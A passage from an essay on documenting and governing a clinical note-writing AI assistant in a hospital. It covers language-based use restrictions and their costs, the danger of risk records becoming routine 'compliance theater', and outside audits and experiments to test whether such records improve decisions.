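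Finally, the organisation should restrict uses that its evidence does not support, and enforce the restriction in software where it can. If nobody has tested the assistant in Polish, a warning in the manual leaves a busy doctor to decide whether to use it. Software that detects the language and switches the assistant off is more reliable, though it also needs testing.

Such restrictions have downsides that the evidence does not show. If the hospital tests the assistant only in English and so limits it to English, Polish-speaking patients lose whatever benefit it brings, and they may wait longer because their doctors have to write the notes. The hospital should compare the risk of using the assistant with the risk of tired doctors writing notes by hand, since they also omit allergies. It should also plan when to test the missing languages, because otherwise the restriction may permanently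 disadvantage the patients it is meant to protect.

### The objection that records become paperwork

Filling in such forms can easily become a routine that changes nothing. The hospital's record covers only missing allergies. Palia and colleagues list wrong doses, omitted negations and notes in the wrong patient's record as further risks of clinical documentation. If the hospital kept one record for each of these four failures and the model were updated every month, staff would have to complete or revise 48 records a year and would soon be tempted to copy the previous one and change the date.

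Palia and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call "compliance theater". They recommend that important entries link to evidence someone can inspect, such as logs or test results, and that staff be free to write "not assessed" or "insufficient evidence" without losing credit for completing the form. The record should preserve disagreements between reviewers and name the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty. The amount of detail should depend on how severe, reversible and uncertain the harm is, so clumsy sentences might need only one line, while allergies might need a full record.

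These safeguards are sensible, but they don't remove the incentive to approve a product the organisation has already bought. An outside check would help more. A regulator or insurer could pick two of the hospital's 48 records at random, ask for the underlying data and repeat some of the tests. Staff who knew this might happen would have a reason to complete all 48 records honestly.

Palia and colleagues say the record should remain a proposal until somebody shows that it improves decisions. In a simple experiment, researchers could give all reviewers the same test results, ask half of them to complete the record, and see whether that half approves fewer unsupported uses or asks for more relevant tests. Meanwhile, the hospital can review its past records. If a year of records has never led anyone to delay a launch, restrict a use or repeat a test, staff are probably filling them in after the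 decision has been made.
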